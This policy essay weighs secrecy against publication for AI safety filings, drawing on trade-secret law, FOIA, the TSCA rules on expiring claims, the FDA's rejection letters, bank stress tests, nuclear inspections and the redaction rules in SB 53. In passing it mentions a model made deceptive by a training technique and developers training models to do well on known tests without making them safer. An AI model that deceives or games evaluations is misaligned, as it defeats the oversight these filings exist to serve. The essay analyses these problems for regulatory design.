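Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, writes that trade secrets can include architecture, training data, computing power, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a developer has reached a particular capability could qualify if the company keeps it secret and rivals would gain from knowing it.

In a footnote to *Monsanto*, the Court explained that a trade secret's value lies in the edge it gives over competitors. If published data reveal that a pesticide has harmful side effects and sales fall, the company has lost money because customers value the product less, not because it has lost a trade secret. The same reasoning should apply to a developer whose model failed a safety test or caused an incident.

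A company can report that a training technique made a model deceptive without describing the technique, which is the trade secret. This answers an objection companies could still raise, that such a report would save rivals from trying the technique themselves.

| Fact about a model | What a competitor could do with it | Claim to be a trade secret |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Copy it | Strong |
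| Computing budget | Estimate the cost of matching the model | Plausible, unless outsiders can already estimate it |
| Safeguard design | Save its own research effort | Plausible |
| Capability of an unreleased model | Learn that the goal is reachable | Plausible until release, when customers can test it |
| Failure of a safety test | Little, except use it in marketing | Weak |
| Occurrence of an incident | Little, except use it in marketing | Weak |

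### What federal agencies may release

Under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, an agency can withhold a company's filing even if it contains no trade secrets. The exemption also covers "commercial or financial information" that the agency obtained from someone outside government and that is privileged or confidential. How much this protects depends largely on what "confidential" means.

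The U.S. Supreme Court case *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store had taken in food stamps. The department released the stores' names and addresses but withheld the sales figures. Under a test that courts had developed since 1974, commercial information was confidential only if its release would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information. The trial judge thought the stores might suffer some harm, but not substantial harm, and ordered the department to release the figures.

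The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test because it found no basis for the test in the statute. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is necessary.

This ruling greatly weakens the distinction in the table. A failed test would make a poor trade secret, but a developer that privately tells federal officials about one can probably keep it from FOIA requesters, because nobody has to show that a competitor would benefit from the information.

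The ruling also matters for Protect Democracy's lawsuit, because the government says the names of trusted partners come from companies' customer lists, and the Court quoted a 1965 Senate report that gave customer lists as an example of what Exemption 4 protects. This is a good argument for withholding the names, but a weaker one for withholding officials' decisions to approve or reject them, since the government did not obtain those decisions from anyone.

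FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold a record but do not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act does require agencies to withhold trade secrets, by making it a crime for a federal employee to disclose them without legal authorization. The Act applies to an agency's official decisions as well as to leaks. Congress can authorize disclosure in another statute, so the Act does not guarantee secrecy, as the Supreme Court held in *Monsanto*.

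### Why a promise made at filing limits later publication

*Monsanto* concerned the test data that companies had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register a pesticide. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing the health, safety and environmental data it filed. In 1978, Congress opened most such data to the public, even where they contained trade secrets. Monsanto sued under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use.

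The Court held that a trade secret is property if state law treats it as property. Whether publication amounted to a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it filed:

- Before October 22, 1972, the pesticide law was silent on whether EPA could disclose the data. Monsanto had no promise to rely on and therefore no claim.
- From then until September 30, 1978, the law let companies mark trade secrets and barred EPA from publishing them. Releasing these data could be a taking.
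- From October 1, 1978, the law warned companies that EPA could publish the data. A company that filed anyway, in return for the right to sell its product, had no claim.

The justices vacated an order that had blocked the law and left its disclosure rules in force, so Hattingh overstates the result in writing that the Court struck down part of the law. A company whose secrets the government had taken could sue for compensation afterwards. An early promise therefore makes publication expensive but doesn't prevent it. Compensation might be modest for AI, because it reflects the competitive edge the company loses, and a training method from several models ago may not provide much of one.

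A company's trade secrets may be protected even if the government never promised to keep them confidential. Justice O'Connor thought that even Monsanto's oldest filings deserved protection, because the Trade Secrets Act and the agency's practice had given the company good reason to expect secrecy. In 2002, as Hattingh recounts, a federal appeals court invalidated a state law that would have let officials publish the ingredients of tobacco products. The court inferred the companies' expectation of secrecy from the country's long tradition of letting them keep their recipes private.

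AI developers are now forming expectations of the same kind. California's permanent exemption for incident reports and internal-use summaries is weaker than the 1972 pesticide law, which barred EPA from publishing trade secrets. But a court could still read the exemption as a promise of confidentiality, particularly for the summaries, which only some state staff may see. If legislators ended the exemption in 2030, the state could probably publish later filings without compensating developers, but it might owe them money for trade secrets in earlier ones. New York is in a better position because its law allows the new office to consider additional publication requirements, which gives developers that file in 2027 some warning.

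A law that published summaries of models used only internally would be easier to challenge than one that published reports on released models, even if it gave developers fair notice. The Court found no taking of the data Monsanto submitted after 1978, partly because the company received a valuable registration in exchange. A developer that must file a summary of a model it never sells gets nothing comparable, and could argue that it never agreed to such an exchange.

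Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders do not know what officials promised, so they cannot tell which records a later administration could publish without owing companies compensation.

### The industry's case

Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected to SB 53's quarterly summaries. In a 2025 letter, most of which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, they warned that the state would need "ironclad safeguards" against theft. They also objected to making companies justify redactions, and preferred not to require companies to disclose trade secrets, cybersecurity information or other confidential material at all.

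There is a real risk that filings will be stolen because the state holds a copy, and that risk would be the same if the law promised permanent secrecy. A thief has no reason to steal a document that is already public. The risk of theft is therefore a better argument for short filings and good security than for withholding them from the public. The argument is strongest against the EU's model reports, which are long and unredacted, and weakest against a summary.

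The letter also quoted the Governor's expert group as a warning against "this level of disclosure". In the quoted passage, the experts wrote that general details about risks can be public without undermining security, but that specific vulnerabilities call for care and advance notice to those who can fix them. The passage is about what to publish, whereas the groups were objecting to summaries that California planned to keep confidential, so it gives their objection little support.

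The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it warns that sharing depends on trust and that its value "erodes quickly" if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or competitive disadvantage. Of these fears, publication bears most directly on competitive disadvantage.

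In March 2025, the Forum's members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but it gives no examples.

This arrangement only partly supports the industry's case. The companies value confidentiality enough to have built legal and technical protections for it, but they are sharing information with their closest competitors, the very companies trade-secret law is supposed to protect them from. Information shared under a duty of confidence can remain a trade secret. Still, six rivals evidently think they can discuss dangerous capabilities without revealing much of commercial value, as long as the rules limit how others use the information.

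### Does publication make companies share less?

The answer probably depends on whether a company is free to say nothing. The Forum makes a similar distinction, describing information sharing as continuous and voluntary, and incident reporting as a formal notice that usually arises from a legal duty. Its warning about trust concerns information sharing.

In 1984, a requester asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for reports by a consortium of nuclear plant operators, starting a dispute that spent eight years in American courts. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the consortium had compiled the reports from candid comments and evaluations by plant employees and had given them to the NRC voluntarily.

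The U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) describes the litigation. The trial court accepted that publication would damage the NRC's supply of information. In 1987, an appeals panel sent the case back and asked for specific evidence of how the quality of the reports would suffer. The trial court again ruled for secrecy, and a second panel again found the evidence insufficient. The full appeals court then took the case and, in August 1992, adopted by seven votes to four a general rule that agencies may withhold commercial information a company gives the government voluntarily if the company would not customarily release it to the public.

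The court reasoned that the government's main concern is continued access to information when companies file by choice, and the information's reliability when they are required to file. This reasoning is sensible, and the consortium could have stopped sending its reports. But the NRC and the industry failed to persuade either of two panels that publication would do damage. The rule protecting voluntary filings rests on a presumption about how companies behave, with little evidence behind it.

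Among these cases, *Monsanto* is the best evidence on compulsory filings. The Supreme Court observed that Monsanto kept expanding its research and submitting data to EPA after the 1978 law opened its data to the public. The company could have avoided disclosure by selling only abroad, and the Court presumed it would do so whenever secrecy was worth more than the American market. This is one company in one industry, and it shows only that the filings continued. Pesticide tests also follow set methods, which limits how vague a company can be.

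A summary of the risks from internal use has no set form, so a developer that expected it to be published could satisfy the law with a few bland paragraphs, and officials might not realize what was missing. This is the reliability problem that the appeals court described, and it is the strongest version of the industry's argument as it applies to state law. Regulators can reduce the problem by specifying what a filing must contain. The EU's Code, for example, requires random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which are harder to make bland.

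US law now gives required filings much the same protection as voluntary ones, although the fear that companies will stop sharing hardly applies to required filings. In *Argus Leader*, the Supreme Court saw no persuasive reason to read "confidential" differently for the two. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Food Marketing Institute* describes the decision as upending more than fifty years of doctrine, because it ended the older test for information that companies were required to supply.

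In AI, the argument that confidentiality makes companies more willing to share applies best to accounts of near misses and early warnings. No state law requires these in full, and the Forum thinks voluntary channels handle them better. The argument should also apply to the federal review, which is voluntary on paper. But the government cannot easily use it while critics have grounds to call the review a licensing system in practice, because if developers feel unable to refuse, officials will get the models whether or not they promise secrecy.

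### How trade-secret claims can empty a transparency law

Hattingh has the opposite worry, that companies will withhold so much that publication laws achieve nothing. In September 2025 he wrote about bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois, all of which let developers redact whatever they considered necessary to protect their trade secrets.

Some of these redactions would be legitimate but still a problem. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents a cheap and effective safety test, which a competitor could copy just by knowing the basic idea. The developer could lawfully remove the whole procedure from its published safety plan, leaving readers unable to judge how good the test was. Other redactions would be doubtful. The definition is so broad that a company hiding something for another reason can usually argue that it is a trade secret, and often only a court can settle the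 question.

One proposal would bar companies from redacting trade secrets that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. Companies could still redact information to protect public safety or national security. An attorney general could contest a trade secret claim after hearing the company's suggestions for other ways to disclose the same information. SB 53 became law without the public-interest limit on trade secret redactions.

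The 1978 pesticide law shows that such a limit can work. It made safety test results public but generally protected manufacturing and quality-control processes. EPA could release even those if it determined that disclosure was necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. EPA could not give the test data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the original company's consent. A similar AI law would publish what a test found and usually protect how the developer built the model. It would be hard to apply to the safety test in Hattingh's example, which is both a method and the public's only evidence that the results mean anything.

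Hattingh probably understates the burden the proposal would place on developers. He points out that the clause would apply only when a company concluded that a secret was indispensable to the public and that it could not convey the point another way. A company that wanted to withhold something would rarely reach that conclusion. The clause would matter mainly if someone else could challenge the company's judgment, so his second proposal may be more important than he suggests, at least in the short run. He ranks the public-interest limit first partly because it would warn companies now, in the manner of the 1978 law, that secrecy has conditions.

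### Secrecy claims that expire

The United States already requires chemical companies to justify most confidentiality claims, under a June 2016 amendment to the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which governs industrial chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review every claim to keep secret the identity of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of most other claims, normally within 90 days. If EPA refuses a claim, it explains why in writing, and the company can appeal to a federal court.

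Most claims also lapse after ten years. According to EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026), the agency notifies the company at least 60 days before a claim expires, and the company has until 30 days before expiry to explain why it still needs secrecy. An extension can last up to ten more years. If the company does nothing, EPA may publish the information without further notice. For a chemical's identity, the ten-year period starts with the first approved claim, so a company cannot restart it by filing again.

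The limit applies to claims made after the reform, which fits the reasoning in *Monsanto*. A company that files a claim under a promise of ten years' confidentiality has little basis for arguing that it expected longer protection.

EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* gives results up to April 2025 for the first part of the reform, and the law firm Bergeson & Campbell reproduced the figures for the first three years.

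| Cases received from June 2016 to | Approved | Denied | Approved in part | Refused at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 523 | 15, of which 10 still open to appeal | 34 | 9% |
| October 2024 | 6,333 | 2,846 | 1,050 | 38% |
| April 2025 | 6,483 | 3,042 | 1,168 | 39% |

The early reviews looked like a formality. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, found that EPA had approved 97.8% of 667 early claims in whole or in part, and criticized the decisions' vague, boilerplate language. But between the last two dates in the table, outright denials rose by 196 and full approvals by only 150.

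These figures are the best available evidence for Hattingh's suspicion about doubtful claims. Nearly two claims in five failed at least partly when officials checked them. The figures combine claims that failed because the information was not confidential with claims that failed because the company had filled in the paperwork badly. The first row is also hard to compare with the others because EPA changed its counting method in 2021, and a submission covering several chemicals now usually counts as several cases.

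EPA's reviews of confidentiality claims are slow. An earlier edition of its *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* listed 7,121 cases under review in October 2024, up from 5,862 three months before, largely because of a periodic reporting cycle. The agency extended its deadline for checking older claims about chemical identities from February 2024 to February 2026. In 2024, it sent out only 254 of 520 final decisions because of problems with its computer systems.

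The expiry rule is too new to judge, since the first claims lapsed on June 22, 2026. The first public list contained 294 claims, all due to expire by August 1, according to the law firm Wiley's *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire* (2026). Several thousand submissions will reach the limit by the end of 2027, according to Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation*. If most companies let their claims lapse instead of renewing them, that will suggest that much of the secrecy was no longer needed.

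Two details could weaken the rule. EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026), a set of slides for companies, explains that if the agency misses its own deadline for notice or review, the information stays secret until the agency completes the overdue step. A long backlog could therefore extend secrecy without any review. For information other than a chemical's identity, a company may also ask EPA to rely on the justification it gave ten years earlier, which is a poor way to find out whether circumstances have changed. However, EPA must review every extension request, not just a sample.

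An AI regulator could copy the structure but should shorten the ten-year limit on commercial claims, which is far too long for AI models. After one or two years, most of the commercial value would probably be gone. The workload would be small. If ten large developers each filed four internal-use summaries a year, California would have 40 to review, while EPA made 464 final decisions in the six months to April 2025. A passage that would help an attacker should not become public just because a commercial claim has expired, so the regulator would need to record which ground the company relied on for each passage and review security claims separately.

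## What publication does for safety and legitimacy

The test for publishing a dangerous finding used an invented figure of $5 million for the value of outside scrutiny. The real value depends on what people do with a published document. Supporters of publication usually claim that it helps outsiders catch errors, leads companies to keep promises that others can check, makes regulators harder to capture, and lets citizens consent to or contest decisions made on their behalf. The fourth claim is mainly moral, but the first three are about consequences, and older industries that mix secrecy with publication offer some evidence for them.

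### Catching errors

An agency that reviews a frontier model has limited staff and a deadline, and its evaluators may share assumptions with the company's. If it publishes the review, people with other expertise can look for mistakes. They can also compare many reviews, which people working on a single case have little reason to do.

The European Medicines Agency publishes assessment reports on drugs it turns down as well as those it approves. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* used these reports to study applications that the agency refused or companies withdrew between 2021 and 2025, and found that weak clinical evidence was the main cause. A company planning a trial can learn from this without repeating the mistake. But the public reports are edited versions of what the agency's expert committee discussed, so they may leave out some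 of its reasons. A few applications had no public report.

In AI, the details a reader needs to find a mistake are often the ones that would help an attacker. A biologist cannot check a statement that a model showed no worrying biological capabilities, but with the test questions and scoring rules, the biologist might notice that the test skipped the hardest laboratory step. Evaluators can do some of this checking without publication, as METR's corrections to company reports show, but only a few have the necessary access.

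In one respect, outside checking matters more in AI than in medicine. A regulator that approves a bad drug will usually find out, because thousands of patients take it. A bad safety assessment of an AI model might lead to no accident for years, and then to a very large one. Experience is therefore a poor guide to whether the assessment was sound, so someone has to find any flaws by reading the reasoning.

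### Checking what companies tell the public

A published safety framework restrains a company only if somebody can compare the promises in it with what the company does. That usually requires a second document, written by someone else. The best evidence on what companies disclose without such a document comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

When the FDA cannot approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. For decades the agency generally kept these letters confidential, so the public learned about a rejection mainly from the company. Peter Lurie, then an associate commissioner at the FDA, and five colleagues compared the two accounts in a 2015 paper in the medical journal *BMJ*. They took 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013, broke each into separate statements of a problem, and looked for matching statements in the company's press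 release (Gaffney, 2015, *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*).

| What the FDA's letters contained | Number | Matched in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of any problem | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about whether the drug works | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new clinical trial | 32 | 19 (59%) |
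| Letters reporting higher death rates in treated patients | 7 | 1 |

According to BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015), companies issued no press release for 18% of the letters, and for another 21% they issued a release that matched nothing in the letter.

The 14% figure probably makes companies look worse than they were. The average letter contained eleven statements, and a company that leaves a minor manufacturing point out of its press release is not hiding much. Companies were far more likely to mention the demand for a new trial, which is usually the most expensive news for investors. The last row is harder to excuse, though it rests on only seven letters. The FDA now cites the study as evidence that companies "often misrepresent" the agency's reasons. The counts don't fully support that claim, because the study measured omissions,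 which are not always misleading.

Companies disclosed even less about the "refuse-to-file" letters that the FDA sends when an application is too deficient to review. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, found that companies had disclosed only 16 of 103 such letters and 35 of the 644 reasons for refusal. More than four-fifths of those reasons were scientific deficiencies.

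Both teams worked at the FDA, and hardly anyone else could have done the research at the time because the letters were secret. In a commentary, *The many problems of the research enterprise*, *BMJ* editor Doshi (2015) pointed out that no company in Lurie's study had released its letter.

This result should carry over to AI fairly well because it depends on companies preferring to describe bad news selectively, and a developer with investors and customers has the same preference. It doesn't depend on how many firms an industry has or how often disasters happen. The study also suggests an inexpensive check that regulators could run. California's Office of Emergency Services and the new office in New York will hold developers' confidential summaries and can read their public reports. Either office could count how often a public report leaves out a risk that the company described in private,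 and publish the count without releasing any filing, though neither state's law requires this.

### The FDA publishes its letters

An FDA task force proposed publishing complete response letters in 2010, but companies objected that the letters contained confidential commercial information. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, considered the idea and dropped it. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, an October 2026 column by the president of an advocacy group, quotes him as writing that the obstacle was instead the number of people the agency would need to redact the letters.

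On July 10, 2025, the FDA published more than 200 letters about drugs it had since approved. On September 4, it released 89 more about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters promptly. It would remove trade secrets and confidential commercial information but keep the companies' names.

Companies seem to have changed what they disclose. BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* reported that analysts who follow drug companies thought rejection announcements had become more detailed. One analyst, Ritu Baral, described a company that had insisted the FDA's reasons were unclear. When she obtained the letter and the meeting minutes, she found them clear and consistent. In February 2026, Disc Medicine published its letter alongside its announcement. But Baral knew of no formal analysis, and analysts benefit from the letters, so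 their impressions are weak evidence. Repeating Lurie's count on letters sent since July 2025 would be a much better test.

Publishing an FDA letter made Ascelia Pharma, which makes a contrast agent for liver scans, more forthcoming. PharmaVoice reported that the company first announced only that the FDA wanted more clinical data and product documentation. Days after the agency posted the letter, Ascelia gave a fuller account. The FDA had objected that a second reading of the trial's images might be biased because of how the new readers were trained. Ascelia replied that those readers had no prior knowledge of the images or earlier results. Publication also let outsiders see the company's answer to its regulator.

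The letters also have legal force that a journalist's question lacks. *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), from the law firm Debevoise, warned clients that investors and enforcement agencies may use the FDA's reasons to challenge company statements in court. This mechanism would work for AI developers only if they have shareholders who can sue, and it protects investors better than anyone else. BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA’s Real-Time CRL Disclosures* makes the same complaint about the drug letters.

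Redaction can undo much of the benefit of publication. The FDA blacked out whole sections of some letters it released in July 2026. Galderma's announcement about its rejected Botox competitor contained more information than the letter the FDA posted, according to PharmaVoice.

The policy has also been unstable. RAPS's *Expert*, a report from a June 2026 conference, describes a lawyer's argument that publishing letters for unapproved drugs violates the FDA's own regulations and may hinder its discussions with companies. By then, the agency had paused the releases after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed manufacturer. The petition's main procedural request was for notice before publication, so that companies could contest the redactions. The agency resumed publication in July. In October, FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) repeated the agency's commitment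 to disclosure, but on November 12, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported another apparent pause. The FDA started publishing the letters without a change in the law or its own regulations, which made the policy easy to start and stop.

### Publication as a penalty

The American audit regulator uses the threat of publication to get audit firms to fix problems. Congress created the regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects the firms that audit listed companies and publishes a report on each inspection, but it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for 12 months. They stay secret permanently unless the firm fails to address them to the board's satisfaction in that time.

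The rule gives a firm a reason to repair its faults, and little reason to hide them from inspectors in the meantime. The threat of publication seems real, since in 2014 the accounting researcher Albert Nagy found that audit firms lost market share after the board published criticisms of this kind. Frontier developers' customers have few alternatives, like large companies choosing an auditor, but switching AI models is usually easier, so developers might lose more business.

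The arrangement's weaknesses are that the board alone decides whether a repair is good enough, the public cannot tell a firm that fixed serious faults from one that had none, and the process can be slow. The board published criticisms from its 2007 inspection of Deloitte in October 2011, a delay that would be far too long for an AI model.

A third difficulty, particular to AI, is that publishing an unfixed fault can help attackers. The board publishes a criticism when the fault remains, which is safe because nobody can use an auditor's poor supervision to attack anything. But if a regulator reported that a developer had still not protected its model weights properly, it would tell thieves that the weights were exposed. The developer would know this and might reasonably doubt that the regulator would publish. The threat of publication therefore works for faults such as late testing, missing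 documentation or a safety team that managers overrule, which are embarrassing but of no use to an attacker. For security faults, a regulator needs a different penalty, such as a fine.

### Secret examinations and public stress tests

Banks are subject to both confidential and public oversight. American supervisors examine large banks continuously and give each a confidential score from 1 to 5 for its overall condition. Since the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve has also run stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would have enough capital to survive a severe recession, and published the results for each bank. The 2013 results included each bank's projected losses and capital levels in a hypothetical recession in which American unemployment rose to 12% and share prices fell by more than half.

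Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks’ Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, two finance and accounting scholars, conclude that publication promotes stability in the banking system as a whole but can make individual banks behave less efficiently. Investors who can see a bank's risks will charge it more for money, which discourages it from taking too many. Against this, they set out four possible costs:

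- Banks lend to each other partly to share risks, and revealing which banks are weak can stop that lending.
- Managers may take short-sighted decisions in order to pass the test.
- Depositors and investors may put too much weight on a public result and less on what they know themselves, causing a run on a bank that could have survived.
- Traders may gather less information of their own, so supervisors can learn less from market prices.

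The effects on lending between banks and on runs depend on features of banking that frontier AI mostly lacks, such as the risk of collapse when customers all leave at once. The concern about managers applies directly, since a developer can train a model to do well on a known test without making it safer. Independent information might also be lost if outside researchers stopped testing models because an official score existed. The evidence from banking is encouraging on that point. In a 2017 study of the Fed's tests, Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner found that publishing results moved share prices and increased trading, most of all for riskier banks, and found no sign that others had reduced their own research. AI researchers can't trade on what they find, so it is harder to say whether they would respond in the same way.

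According to Chicago Booth, Goldstein and Sapra recommend that the Fed keep its test models secret so that banks cannot prepare for them, but publish each bank's risks in detail by type of asset, country and maturity, so that others can tell whether a bank cheated to pass. An AI regulator could similarly keep its test tasks secret and publish what kinds of capability it tested, roughly how each model performed, and how the developer responded. This is compatible with the NSA's case for a classified benchmark, though publishing a cyber score for an unreleased model might still help attackers decide which model to steal.

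The case for keeping ordinary bank examinations secret is that bankers talk more frankly to examiners in private. *Disclosure of stress test results* examines this with a mathematical model. When results are secret, a bank will admit its problems only if the regulator treats it more leniently than they warrant. Investors expect this leniency and charge the bank more for uninsured loans. A regulator that publishes results avoids some of this but spends more on monitoring and demands too much capital. The model also suggests that publication is more likely to be the better policy when the regulator's own measurements are very inaccurate, as tests of frontier AI models probably are.

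Others think a stress test works because its results are published. In 2020, the Fed planned not to publish individual banks' results from a special test of the pandemic's effects. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti, in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows*, objected that "the main point of a supervisory stress test is disclosure". Their argument is strongest during a panic, when people assume the worst of every bank whose condition they cannot see. In December, the American agencies' vague warning about encryption had a similar effect on a small scale, leaving people guessing.

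### Nuclear power's two systems

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) posts inspection reports on the country's nuclear plants and grades most safety findings by color, from green for the least serious to red for the most serious. It withholds the details of findings about plant security, which could help an attacker. Plant operators also run a private inspection system through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. This is the consortium whose reports were at issue in the 1992 case on voluntary filings. Its teams inspect and rate plants. The institute keeps the ratings from the public, but operators learn how they compare with each other, and the industry's insurer considers the ratings.

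Every American plant is subject to both systems, so it is hard to know how much credit either deserves for the safety record since 1979. The private ratings also depend on unusual conditions. Operators know that a serious accident at one plant could close the others, and many do not compete for the same customers. A serious accident at one AI developer would probably bring restrictions on the rest, but the developers compete fiercely, and the Frontier Model Forum does not grade its members.

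The NRC's own practice is easier to copy. For years, it has withheld some findings from routine plant inspections for security reasons without withholding them all.

### Regulators under observation

A regulator can be captured without being corrupt. Its officials may hear from companies every day but almost never from the public, depend on those companies for information, and hope to work for them later. AI oversight is unusually exposed to capture because the few developers that supply the information are also obvious future employers for the people who review it.

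Publication should help by letting rivals, journalists and legislators compare how officials treated similar cases. For this, the regulator must publish its own decisions, since readers can learn little from a company's filing about how officials judged it. Goldstein and Sapra describe this benefit in banking, where publishing stress-test results would expose supervisors' methods, and their treatment of banks that failed, to criticism even if investors learned nothing new.

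Publishing their decisions can also make honest officials worse at their jobs. The economist Prat, then at the London School of Economics, showed this with a mathematical model in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005). He distinguishes between seeing what an expert did and seeing how it turned out. His example is abstract, but it translates easily to an official who must stop or approve AI models.

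Suppose that half of all models are dangerous and half of all officials are able. An able official always recognizes a dangerous model but can only guess about a safe one. A less able official guesses every time. Nobody, including the official, knows which kind of official this is, and the official wants the public to think "able". The public sees each decision and later learns whether the model was dangerous. If officials followed their own evidence, the public would put the chance that an official is able at:

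| | The model was dangerous | The model was safe |
|---|---|---|
| Official stopped it | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Official approved it | 0 | 1/2 |

Stopping a model never makes an official look worse than approving it, and sometimes makes the official look much better. Officials therefore stop every model, even when their evidence suggests it is safe. They are right only half the time, and the public learns nothing about which officials are competent.

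Now suppose the public learns only whether the official was right. The official does best by following the evidence and is right five times in eight. The public's estimate of the probability that the official is able rises to 3/5 after a correct decision and falls to 2/5 after a wrong one.

The direction of the bias depends on the assumptions. If people thought that only an able official could recognize a safe model, officials would approve too much. In general, officials whose actions are visible tend to do whatever an able official is expected to do, and to ignore private evidence that points the other way. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant quoted by BioSpace, expects a milder effect at the FDA, where officials who know their letters will become public "will be writing them differently".

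Prat's better alternative, publishing the consequences of decisions rather than the decisions themselves, is mostly unavailable in AI. If an official stops a model, nobody finds out what it would have done, and if an official approves one, years without an accident are little evidence that it was safe. The public would rarely learn whether a decision was right without also learning what it was. Prat also found that information about actions and information about consequences complement each other. This suggests delaying publication of a decision until there is evidence about how it turned out, even when the decision contains nothing an attacker could use.

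The model also leaves out capture, since its officials want to look competent and have no wish to please a company. Where the main worry is favoritism, the public needs to see the decisions, because a captured official's mistakes all benefit the same people. The model gives no reason to hide the rules officials apply, which are the same for every case. It is mainly an argument against publishing each official's verdict on each AI model at the moment of decision.

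### Consent and delegation

The argument from legitimacy does not depend on this evidence. If two agencies stopped the same models and prevented the same accidents, but one published its rules and the reasons for its decisions and the other published nothing, neither would be better for safety. Yet many people would think the secret agency had treated the public badly, because its officials decide which risks other people must live with and those people have no chance to object. On this view, power over people is legitimate only if they can find out how officials use it and can accept or contest it. Bovens's second purpose of accountability, democratic control, rests on the same idea.

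The argument is much stronger for publishing some things than others. To object to a decision, a citizen needs to know who made it, under what authority, and how much risk the officials thought acceptable, but doesn't need to know the steps of an attack on a cipher.

The main reply is that voters can consent to secrecy. They elect governments that run intelligence agencies, and few expect to see the agents' names. Prat himself notes that voters may choose to forgo national security information to keep it from hostile countries. Citizens also delegate most technical subjects because they have no time to judge them, and publication might not give them much to judge. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, quoted in The Living Library's *The Curious Side Effects of Medical Transparency*, argues that experts lose a good deal of information when they must account for themselves to nonexperts, because they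 end up reporting what outsiders can follow, which may not be what matters.

This reply is strong, but it works only if voters know that they have delegated something, roughly on what terms, and how to take it back. California's exemption for confidential filings meets these conditions because it is in a public statute. The federal review of AI models meets them less well, because Congress has not voted on it and its terms are secret. A voter who dislikes the arrangement does not know what to ask a candidate to change, much as voters could not object to interpretations of surveillance law that a court had adopted in secret.

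Consent to secrecy does not end the duty to explain either. Hayes, writing about algorithms in justice and security, treats openness as a duty that sufficiently good reasons can override but never remove. On this view, an official who withholds a test result for a good reason would still have to tell the public that reason, and would have to publish the result once the reason no longer applied.

A survey could show whether people would agree to this kind of delegation, but only if it described the tradeoff. Most people would probably favor publishing AI safety findings if asked only about that, and fewer would if the question mentioned that some findings could help attackers.

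Delegation also covers only the people who can vote. A severe accident at an American developer could kill people abroad, who vote for neither the Governor of California nor the President, and American voters cannot consent on their behalf. Foreign governments could negotiate for access, but their people may never get any account except a published one.

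## Redacted reports and who checks the redactions

A redacted report is a published document with some passages removed. Redaction lets a company or regulator release most of what it wrote while withholding the parts that would help an attacker or a rival. Readers have to trust whoever removed the passages, because they can't check the decision without the missing text.

### How a redaction rule works

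California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy, has a fairly complete rule for redacting the safety frameworks and transparency reports that developers must publish. The developer writes the full document and marks the passages it wants to remove. Each redaction must be necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The published version must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy permits. The developer must keep the redacted information for five years, though the act does not state when the five years begin.

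Readers depend mostly on the developer's description of what was removed. If a developer writes "two paragraphs on how our filters recognize questions about nerve agents, removed for public safety", readers know what kind of information is missing and can judge whether the reason fits. They can't do that if the developer writes only "Confidential information removed". The act sets no minimum level of detail, and a developer may write less if a fuller description would itself reveal sensitive information.

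New York's law permits the same redactions, but its office could probably use its broader rule-making power to specify how detailed the descriptions must be. California would probably need a new law to do the same.

Neither state appoints anyone to compare the redacted report with the original, which the developer must keep for five years but does not have to file. California's Attorney General could presumably obtain the original in a lawsuit over a misleading statement, but would first need a reason to suspect the company had made one. Redactions must be "necessary", which is a strict standard, but only the company knows whether a removal meets it. When EPA officials checked chemical companies' secrecy claims, nearly two in five failed at least in part.

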